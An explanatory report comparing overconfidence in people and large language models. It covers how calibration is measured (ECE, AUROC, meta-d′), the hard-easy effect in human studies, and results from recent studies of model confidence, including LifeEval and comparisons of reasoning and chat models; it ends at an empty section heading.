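# Overconfidence and the defence of earlier answers in language models, compared with people

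## How confidence is measured in people and in language models

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can give a numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Psychologists have collected such estimates from people for decades and have found that people are, on average, more confident than their accuracy warrants. Studies of language models report the same tendency. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Other experiments have found that people tend to defend a choice once they have made it, and that models often keep an earlier answer when it is still in their input.

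How well findings about people and language models can be compared depends on how researchers measured confidence. In this report, confidence means an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, and it does not imply that the person or model feels sure. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures describe those models rather than language models in general.

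### What an answer is, for a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature affects which token the program picks. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks a less probable one, so the same question can produce different answers.

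A language model works from a text called its context. When a user asks a follow-up question, the program supplies the whole conversation again, including the model's first answer, labelled as the model's own. The model has no separate memory of having worked the answer out. An experimenter can therefore replace it with any other answer, a substitution that a person would usually notice. Michael and colleagues did this with HaluEval, a collection of correct and deliberately false answers that other researchers had prepared. In the prompt, they told each model that it had already answered the question, presented the prepared text as its earlier answer, and asked only for the probability that this answer was correct.

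Training also affects how a model reports confidence. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and such a model may respond to a question with more questions. Further training on example conversations, and often on human ratings of the model's replies, produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and so can give a confidence figure in the required format. The ratings may distort that figure. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite evidence that human raters mark down replies that express uncertainty, which would train models to express less of it.

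### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Under the standard definition, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a proportion p of all answers with confidence p should be correct, for every p from 0 to 1. For example, about eighty of a hundred answers at 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. One wrong answer at 90% confidence is no evidence of poor calibration, since one in ten such answers should be wrong.

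The simplest summary compares two averages:

overconfidence = average confidence − average accuracy

A positive result is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The trouble is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids this. A researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

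ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0.

Suppose that a person or a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
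|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% | −5 points |
| All (average 78%) | 100 | 71 | 29 | 71% | +7 points |

Overconfidence is 0.78 − 0.71 = 0.07, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. ECE is larger because the answers given with 60% confidence were right more than 60% of the time. This underconfidence offsets part of the other group's overconfidence in the signed figure, whereas ECE adds the sizes of the two errors.

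Neither figure measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call this metacognitive sensitivity, and the usual measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the 71 right and 29 wrong answers form 71 × 29 = 2,059 pairs. In 45 × 14 = 630 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%, and another 1,039 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56.

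This respondent is only modestly overconfident, but it can barely tell its good answers from its bad ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the respondent had written 75% instead of 90%, and 65% instead of 60%, both overconfidence and ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.56. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a program that labels ten pictures as cats, each with 70% confidence, when only seven of them show cats. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the three mistakes. By contrast, Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers moderately well (an AUROC of 0.778) but was higher than its accuracy.

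Published ECE values do not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the results of Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o has an ECE of 0.24 on the HaluEval answers, and DeepSeek-V3 has the same ECE on reading questions from the SAT, the American college-entrance test. But GPT-4o's average confidence was 24 percentage points above its accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3's was 22 points below.

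ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all 100 answers of the worked example into a single bin lowers it from 0.11 to 0.07, because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel before the absolute value is taken. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that a binned estimate can miss some forms of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that ECE falls as the data set grows, even when calibration stays the same. Small samples leave chance gaps in the bins, and these add up because ECE uses their absolute values. Michael and colleagues had 2,503 usable true-or-false questions but only 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, so a difference of a few hundredths in ECE between the two sets means little.

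The AUROC has a different weakness, which Fleming and Lau (2014) explain for human subjects in *How to measure metacognition*. It varies with performance on the task, though not with a general habit of giving high or low ratings. Someone who guesses every answer cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, because they are right only by chance. A person will therefore seem to have better self-knowledge on an easy test than on a hard one. To correct for this, Fleming and Lau prefer to use d′, a measure of how well the person does the task. They calculate the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence, call it meta-d′, and divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the decisions, and 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) raises the same issue for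 language models. When a model and a group of people differ widely in accuracy, a difference in raw AUROC is poor evidence that either has better insight into its own knowledge.

### Getting the number

The direct way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, which gives the model's stated confidence. For true-or-false questions, Michael and colleagues asked each model to reason briefly, answer, and give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option and used the one for the chosen option.

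The human counterpart of a model's stated confidence is the item rating. In a 1977 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they were to be right, on a scale from 50% to 100%. Of all these measures, stated confidence and item ratings are the closest to comparable, provided that the questions and the scale match. A scale that starts at 50% makes sense with two options, since anyone below 50% should switch to the other one, but the models' scale for such questions started at 0. Asking for a probability on every option, as the multiple-choice prompts did, also draws attention to the alternatives in a way that asking only "how sure are you?" does not.

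Stated confidence figures are also coarse. On one of the question sets, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before the answer. People round in much the same way. Rounding produces ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5 regardless of what the respondent knows.

A researcher with access to the model's calculations can measure confidence without asking the model about it, by reading the probability of the tokens in its answer. For a question with options A to D, this means the probability of each letter at the point where the model gives its answer. Steyvers and Peters describe a variant called p(true) for open questions, where one correct answer can be worded in many ways. After the model answers, the researcher uses a second prompt to ask it whether that answer is true,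 and takes the probability of "true" relative to "false".

Token probabilities give a finer measure of confidence than a model's stated confidence, but they measure how likely a piece of text is, which the preceding text can strongly influence. Michael and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning contained a phrase such as "the answer should be C", the letter C became highly probable as the next answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Some companies also withhold some or all token probabilities. OpenAI's o3 gave none, and GPT-4o gave them only for the top five tokens at each step.

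Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually discriminate better between right and wrong answers than stated confidence does. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases for the models where they could compare the two, GPT-4o and two Llama models. These results are compatible because one concerns discrimination and the other calibration, and because written reasoning had compromised the token probabilities in the second study. Researchers cannot read anything comparable to a token probability from a person. The nearest parallels are indirect signs from behaviour, such as how long a rat will wait for a reward after making a choice. Token probabilities are also part of the evidence on a separate question, whether a model's stated confidence reflects any internal signal.

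Researchers can measure a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question several times at a temperature above zero and taking the share of matching answers as the confidence. Eight matching answers out of ten give 80%. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles a theory of the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which a person's certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind. However, a person who hears the same question ten times remembers the earlier replies, whereas each run of the model starts without them. Agreement also measures only how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time and score 100%.

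Another method asks people to estimate their score on a whole test. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave 82 students eighteen ten-question quizzes and asked them to assign a probability to each possible score, from 0 to 10. The students did this before each quiz and again after taking it, before they learned the result. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Full certainty earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, and hedged estimates earned amounts in between. Models receive no such payment during a test, only an instruction to be honest.

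Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. In one version, a model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, it read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and a separate prompt collected the answers. Because an estimated score covers the whole set of questions, it can be compared with another estimated score but not with an average of ratings for individual answers. Timing also matters, because the answer-free estimate comes after the questions and before the answers, and Moore and Healy's students gave no estimate at that stage.

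The method used to measure confidence can change the result more than the choice of model does. Llama-3-70B answered between 34% and 38% of expert-level physics questions correctly under every method that Xu and colleagues tried. Its ECE was 0.47 when it stated its confidence along with the answer, 0.26 when the prompt asked for its best few guesses with a probability for each, and about 0.26 when confidence was taken from token probabilities. A method that combined three repeated samples with their stated confidence gave 0.56, and the answer-free method gave 0.17. A claim that a model is badly overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its confidence was measured.

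Interval estimates suit questions with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile. The experimenter asks for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the true value. Nine in ten of these ranges should contain it, but Moore and Healy cite studies in which fewer than half did. Michael and colleagues built a similar test, LifeEval. A typical item gives an American's sex and current age. The respondent guesses the age at which that person will die, then estimates how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers take the actual probability from official life tables, so they can score each answer without waiting for an outcome.

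LifeEval gives the model the width of a range and asks for a probability, the reverse of the human interval tests, which give people a probability and ask them to choose the width. People's answers depend on how they are asked about the same uncertainty, so the human interval results and the LifeEval results should not be put on the same scale.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists had long used the word "overconfidence" for errors that need not occur together. Moore and Healy separated three of them.

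Overestimation is believing that one performed better than one did. A student who answered three of ten quiz questions correctly but believes he answered five correctly has overestimated his score by two.

Overplacement is thinking that one is better than others when one is not, as with a driver who puts herself in the top tenth of drivers in her town although half of them drive better. Moore and Healy measure it as

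overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other person) − (actual own score − actual score of the other person)

The second bracket subtracts the actual difference in scores, because some people really are better than others. A student who expects to score 8 and expects a classmate to score 6 has an overplacement of 2 if both score 7, and 0 if she beats the classmate by two points.

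Overprecision is being too certain of what one believes. Suppose a commuter is 90% sure that his drive to work takes between 30 and 35 minutes, but on half of all days it takes longer. His range is too narrow, even if his best guess is reasonable.

Of these, overplacement is the hardest to apply to a language model, which has no obvious group of peers. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compared the results with the models' estimates for themselves. Their formula also reverses Moore and Healy's order of subtraction, so a positive score means the model rated the other person too highly relative to itself, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. Anyone comparing the two sets of results has to change the sign of one first.

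Most research on models relies on item ratings, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Suppose a woman answers "liqueur" to the absinthe question with 95% confidence, but is right on only 75% of questions of this kind. She has overestimated her chance of success by 20 points, and she is also 20 points too certain of a single belief. These are the same error, because the answer can only be right or wrong, so giving it a 95% chance of being right leaves exactly 5% for doubt. Nor could she be too sure that she was wrong, because with two options she would then be too sure of "precious stone" and would have chosen it.

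When a test is scored out of ten, a student can underestimate her score and still be overprecise. For example, she may be almost certain that she scored 3 when she actually scored 6. Moore and Healy could detect such cases because each student gave a probability for every possible score. Comparing the average of that distribution with her actual score shows over- or underestimation, and the spread shows how precise she thought her knowledge was.

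Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their item measure mixes overestimation with overprecision (being too certain of an estimate), so their gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy could be called either. The quiz estimates of Xu and colleagues only partly solve this problem. Each is a single number out of ten with no range around it, so it can show that a model overestimated its score but not how certain the model was of the estimate.

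## Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

People are more overconfident on harder questions, and on very easy ones they are often underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Language models show it too, which matters for explaining it, because some accounts of the effect in people rely on pride or self-protection and others rely only on arithmetic.

### The effect in people

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on the effect in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the field, had already summarised them. Participants chose between two answers and then gave the chance, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. Across 16 experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two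 was 0.91. Participants evidently noticed when the questions were harder, but they did not lower their confidence enough.

Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches. In the other, they studied stock charts and predicted whether each price would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% and 47% right, and were no more accurate when they were more confident. In a handwriting task, participants who had studied ten correctly labelled samples told European from American writers 71% of the time, and were much better calibrated than a group that had studied unlabelled samples and got 51% right.

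The researchers checked whether their method had created the effect. They had first compared easy and hard questions within one long test, where people might settle on a single level of confidence. So they gave a hard test to 48 new participants and an easy test to 45 others, and the pattern was the same. They also tested whether experts judge their own knowledge better. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on each part and were equally well calibrated on both, so expertise in the subject made no visible difference when difficulty was equal.

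### How the effect can arise without a motive

Suppose that confidence follows accuracy only partly:

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives overconfidence = 0.4 − 0.5 × accuracy, so overconfidence falls by half a point for every point of accuracy gained. This decline occurs because the slope in the original equation, 0.5, is below 1, and no wish to look competent is needed to explain it. The constant 0.4 determines where overconfidence turns into underconfidence.

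Random error is enough to make confidence follow accuracy only partly, a pattern the formula does not explain. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. A participant knows these figures but mistakes a quarter of the easy questions for hard ones and a quarter of the hard questions for easy ones. Her average confidence on the easy questions is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. On the hard questions it is 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Her confidence and accuracy both average 75% over the whole test, so she has no overall bias.

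Sorting the same answers by confidence seems to reverse the result. A quarter of her 90% answers came from hard questions, so only 82.5% of them are right, and her high confidence looks excessive. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used similar reasoning to reconcile two bodies of research. Studies of how confidence varies with the true probability had generally found people too cautious, while calibration studies, which examine how accuracy varies with confidence, had found them overconfident. Random error can produce both findings at once, even when the judgments behind the stated figures are perfectly calibrated.

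Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two further sources of the effect. One is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%, so a slip in reporting can only lower the stated confidence of a person who is certain and raise that of a person who is guessing. The researchers estimated the size of such slips from almost 40,000 responses collected in their laboratory. Slips of that size would by themselves produce about 6 points of overconfidence when half the answers are right and 6 points of underconfidence when all of them are.

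The other source is luck. Suppose four people each know enough to get 75% right in the long run, and each reports 75% confidence. On a short test, two happen to score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky pair appear underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky pair overconfident by 5, although all four are well calibrated. Because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, any luck that raises a person's accuracy score lowers their overconfidence score by the same amount.

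Under all of these mechanisms, overconfidence should change to underconfidence at about 75% correct on a scale from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's data show the change at roughly that point.

### Explanations from motive, and replies to them

Some psychologists have attributed overconfidence to a wish to think well of oneself. Others have proposed that people search their memory for evidence supporting the answer they chose and neglect evidence against it. Either process should make people overconfident on easy questions as well as hard ones, and neither explains underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues therefore looked for overconfidence where the statistical explanations do not predict it. They examined studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions chosen at random from a defined subject, and found none in which people answered more than 75% of the questions correctly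 and were significantly overconfident.

Comparisons with other people are also hard to explain by motive. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their scores on difficult tasks but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. A general wish to feel superior would not lead people to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. Moore and Healy propose instead that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so their estimates of their own scores are too moderate and their estimates of other people's scores are more moderate still.

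A separate dispute concerns the choice of questions. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so quizzes contain many questions on which a sensible guess is wrong. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of such selected questions with 35 samples drawn at random, for example from a list of all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively.

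Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random samples of questions were easier than the selected ones, so the hard-easy effect would account for the difference in overconfidence. Their own random samples, on subjects such as voting rates and education levels in American states, were harder and produced overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues replied by comparing selected and random samples of equal difficulty. When 65% of answers were right in both, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones, so difficulty explains only part of the difference.

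They then corrected 17 of their own random samples for the limited scale and for luck. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy. After both corrections, it fell by 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may build up when the corrections are combined.

This evidence shows that general-knowledge tests can produce the hard-easy effect without a self-serving motive, but motives may still matter in other cases. Juslin and colleagues accept that people may flatter themselves when they judge their intelligence or their prospects in life. An experiment by Sieber, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, suggests that stakes can matter on factual questions too. Students assigned complete certainty to one option in 90% of their responses when their scores on a multiple-choice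 exam counted towards their grades, compared with 77% when the scores did not count. Their calibration also seemed worse when the scores counted, though there were too few uncertain responses to be sure.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Researchers can use language models to look for the effect in systems whose confidence should be less influenced by motives such as pride. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their planned analyses in advance. They report overall averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. These averages are hard to reproduce from the results they list for each model, which give about 81% and 72% when weighted by the number of usable questions, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 points either way.

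The average conceals large differences between the sets. Averaging the published results of the eleven models gives the following figures.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 points |
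| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 points |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |
| SAT reading questions | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, except for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, which was overconfident on all of them. But difficulty alone does not explain how the sets rank by overconfidence. The models were more overconfident on BoolQ than on LifeEval, although they got far more BoolQ questions right. The sets also differ in subject, format and number of options, any of which could affect confidence. Only LifeEval was built to compare confidence by difficulty, and comparing the existing sets this way was an afterthought.

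The LSAT results allow a closer comparison, because the same 86 puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 96% right on average, with 94% confidence. The other seven models got 37% right, with 78% confidence. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence. GPT-4o, for example, answered 36% of the puzzles correctly with an average confidence of 86%.

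### Varying difficulty alone

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test on age at death, to vary the difficulty of a question while keeping its subject and wording the same. A guess is much more likely to fall within 20 years of the true age than within 1 year. The person's current age also affects the difficulty. For a man who is already 80, a range of 20 years either way covers nearly every possibility.

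The official life tables, published by the US Social Security Administration, give the probability q that a person of a certain sex and age dies before the next birthday. The chance of dying at a particular age is the probability S of living that long, multiplied by q for that age. Adding up the ages within r years of a guess k gives

true chance = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Suppose, with invented figures, that q, the chance that a person who reaches a given age dies at that age, is 0.20 at 90, 0.25 at 91 and 0.30 at 92. A person alive at 90 then has a 0.20 chance of dying at 90, a 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 chance of dying at 91, and a 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.18 chance of dying at 92. A guess of 91 therefore has a 58% chance of being within one year of the actual age at death.

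The researchers repeated this calculation for every possible guess to find the best one. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best guess's chance of success. Averaged over all the questions, the best guesses had a 56.8% chance of success and the models' guesses had a 53.4% chance. The models thus guessed ages nearly as well as anyone could, and their larger errors were in the confidence they attached to their guesses.

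At a range of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. At 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true chance rose by 82, which gives a slope of 0.56, close to the 0.5 in the worked example above.

LifeEval also avoids one problem that Juslin and colleagues found in human studies. The life tables give the exact chance of success, so a lucky or unlucky run of outcomes cannot make a model look underconfident or overconfident. The ends of the scale may still affect the results, since an estimate of a true 9.6% chance can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

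Michael and colleagues favour the statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Their results fit it, but any cause of a low slope would produce the same pattern, whether noise or a habit of giving similar confidence figures for every question. In LifeEval, the prompt states the range, so a model has the information it needs to lower its confidence.

### Reasoning models and chat models

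Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated a coefficient for how much overconfidence rises as LifeEval questions get harder. A coefficient of 0 means overconfidence does not change with difficulty. A model that always guessed the best age and gave the same confidence would have a coefficient of 1. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 2 points in reasoning models and 7 in chat models.

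The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. Stated confidence correlated with the true chance of success at 0.94 in reasoning models and 0.48 in chat models. The reasoning models were not overconfident on average on this test, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of success.

| Model | Type | Hard-easy coefficient | ECE | Multiples of 5% | Clear use of life tables |
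|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.031 | 29% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.025 | 18% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.040 | 90% | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.029 | 70% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.063 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.098 | 49% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.085 | 100% | 0.0% |
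| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.124 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.185 | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.142 | 100% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.267 | 100% | 0.0% |

The chat models' heavier rounding cannot explain the hard-easy effect. Rounding changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, while the error at a range of 1 year averaged almost 25 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its figures but had one of the lower coefficients.

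The last column is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the life tables are public and some models were probably trained on them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found clear use of specific life-table values in 22% of all responses, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A model that can recall the life table can calculate the correct probability, so its good calibration on LifeEval may reflect memory and arithmetic more than insight into its own uncertainty.

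The hard-easy effect and the contrast between the types of model both remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the 4,188 responses with no sign of such knowledge. The average coefficients for the two types were 0.197 and 0.728. However, only 35 to 45 responses were left from each of the three reasoning models that had used the tables most, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The strongest remaining evidence for the contrast comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from the same company, with 692 and 483 responses left. Their coefficients were 0.177 and 0.264, well below GPT-4o's 0.598 on its remaining responses.

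The advantage of reasoning models was also less consistent on other questions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in the prepared HaluEval answers, of which 52% were correct. It was the most overconfident model on that set. On the LSAT puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 39 points overconfident and o3 was 15 points underconfident.

Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' better results with a finding that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. An experiment could test this idea, but these results do not, because the models differed in much more than whether they reasoned at length. The researchers also caution that all LifeEval questions are alike, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. They suspect that models had seen the answers to some of the other question sets, such as SciQ, during training. They left out 54 responses in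 which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", and these may be where models expressed doubt most clearly.

### Comparing the response to difficulty with people's

Xu and colleagues compared models' results with human data published by Moore and Healy. They tested three 2024 models (Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did, especially for Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet.

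GPT-4o's confidence fell less than its accuracy as questions got harder. It answered ten questions at a time and estimated its score. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% on high-school biology to 38.9% on expert chemistry, a drop of about 56 points, while its estimate fell from 99.7% to 69.4%, a drop of about 30 points. GPT-4o was overconfident in all nine combinations of subject and level, including the easiest. Like people, it became more overconfident as difficulty increased, but it did not show the underconfidence that people show on easy tasks, even though Xu and colleagues describe models in general as underconfident on such tasks.

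The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people has a serious weakness. Moore and Healy's questions were not available, so the people and the models answered different ones. Moore and Healy also paid their students for accurate estimates. These differences in questions or procedure could explain a flatter line for models. It may be easier to recognise that one has never heard of the subject of a quiz question than that a physics exam problem is harder than it looks.

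### Asking for confidence before any answer

Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence on hard questions with answer-free confidence estimation, in which a model estimates its score without giving any answers. Averaging the ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level gives these results:

| Model | Confidence with each answer | Score estimated while answering ten | Score estimated without answering |
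|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The paper reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o compared with the usual method, but its detailed results show that reduction for Claude 3 Sonnet and one of about 43% for GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table are the better comparison because the model estimates a score out of ten in both. Removing the answers improved calibration for all three models. The researchers also tested four other models, including Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. On expert physics, these models' estimates fell by 7 to 28 points, while their accuracy hardly changed.

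Lowering a model's confidence helps on hard questions but can do harm on easy ones, so it isn't the same as making the model respond better to difficulty. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B gets 90% right, its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.014 with the usual method to 0.171 with the answer-free one. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4o's confidence fell from 87% to 25% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 36%, so it became underconfident.

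On the science questions, GPT-4o's estimates responded more to difficulty under the answer-free method. They fell by 48 points between high-school biology and expert chemistry, compared with 30 without that method, although accuracy dropped by almost the same amount in both cases. The estimates from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed relatively flat, and most of their improvement seems to come from lower estimates overall.

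Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that producing an answer dominates the model's processing and leads it to give a standard confidence figure. Alternatively, a model may be more confident in an answer because it produced that answer, and the answer-free prompt contains no answer for it to favour. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six openly available models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

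### Confidence that follows a role

Xu and colleagues also found that a model's estimate depends on the person it is asked about or told to be. When they compared an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person, all three models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, although their answers stayed about equally accurate.

The prompts make this result less surprising. To collect answers, the researchers told the model that it was a layman. To collect the estimate, they described a layman called A and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate is a reasonable prediction about a real layman. The model fails at the role-play, because it still answers as accurately as before when told to be a layman. The experiment does show that the estimates depend on the description of the person and little on how the model performs in that role.

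A second experiment removed this ambiguity by addressing the model as "you" in both prompts and giving it a race, a gender and an age group. Accuracy again changed little. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every role, and more so when playing women than when playing men. They also gave lower estimates when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing people in between. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same in every role. The paper is inconsistent about race. One passage describes the Asian role as more confident than the others, and another describes it as less confident.

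These shifts suggest that a model's estimate does not directly reflect its chance of success. If it did, changing the age or gender in the prompt would change the estimate only when accuracy also changed.

### Results published in 2026

Newer work suggests that the effect has not disappeared. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares the self-assessments of twelve models on standard and hard tasks. One measure is the chance of success implied by the effort a model reports for a task, minus its accuracy. On this measure, all twelve models shifted towards overestimating their success on the hard tasks, by 3 to 24 points. The GPT model went from overestimating its success by 1.5 points to overestimating it by 25.7, and the Gemini model from 1.8 to 8.5. The Claude model underestimated its success on both kinds of task, by 17 points on the standard ones and 6 on the hard ones.

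These shifts are in reported effort, not stated confidence, so they are indirect evidence for the hard-easy effect as defined here. *Beyond Confidence* also reports stated confidence on the standard tasks, where the Claude model was 2.5 points underconfident, the GPT and Gemini models were about 10 points overconfident, and several small open models were overconfident by 35 points or more.

In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They could identify the hardest problems, but below that level their ratings had little connection with how often they succeeded. This may be one cause of their overconfidence, because a model that cannot tell which problems it will fail has no good basis for lowering its confidence on them. Adding a misleading detail also did the most damage on problems the model had rated easy.

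These results are better evidence that the effect persists than of how large it is in the leading models of 2026. *Beyond Confidence* identifies the large commercial models only by family, such as GPT or Claude, and the economics experiment concerns difficulty ratings rather than probabilities. Running LifeEval on current models would give a more direct answer, but researchers would first have to deal with the growing likelihood that the models have learned the life tables.

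## People and models tested on the same questions

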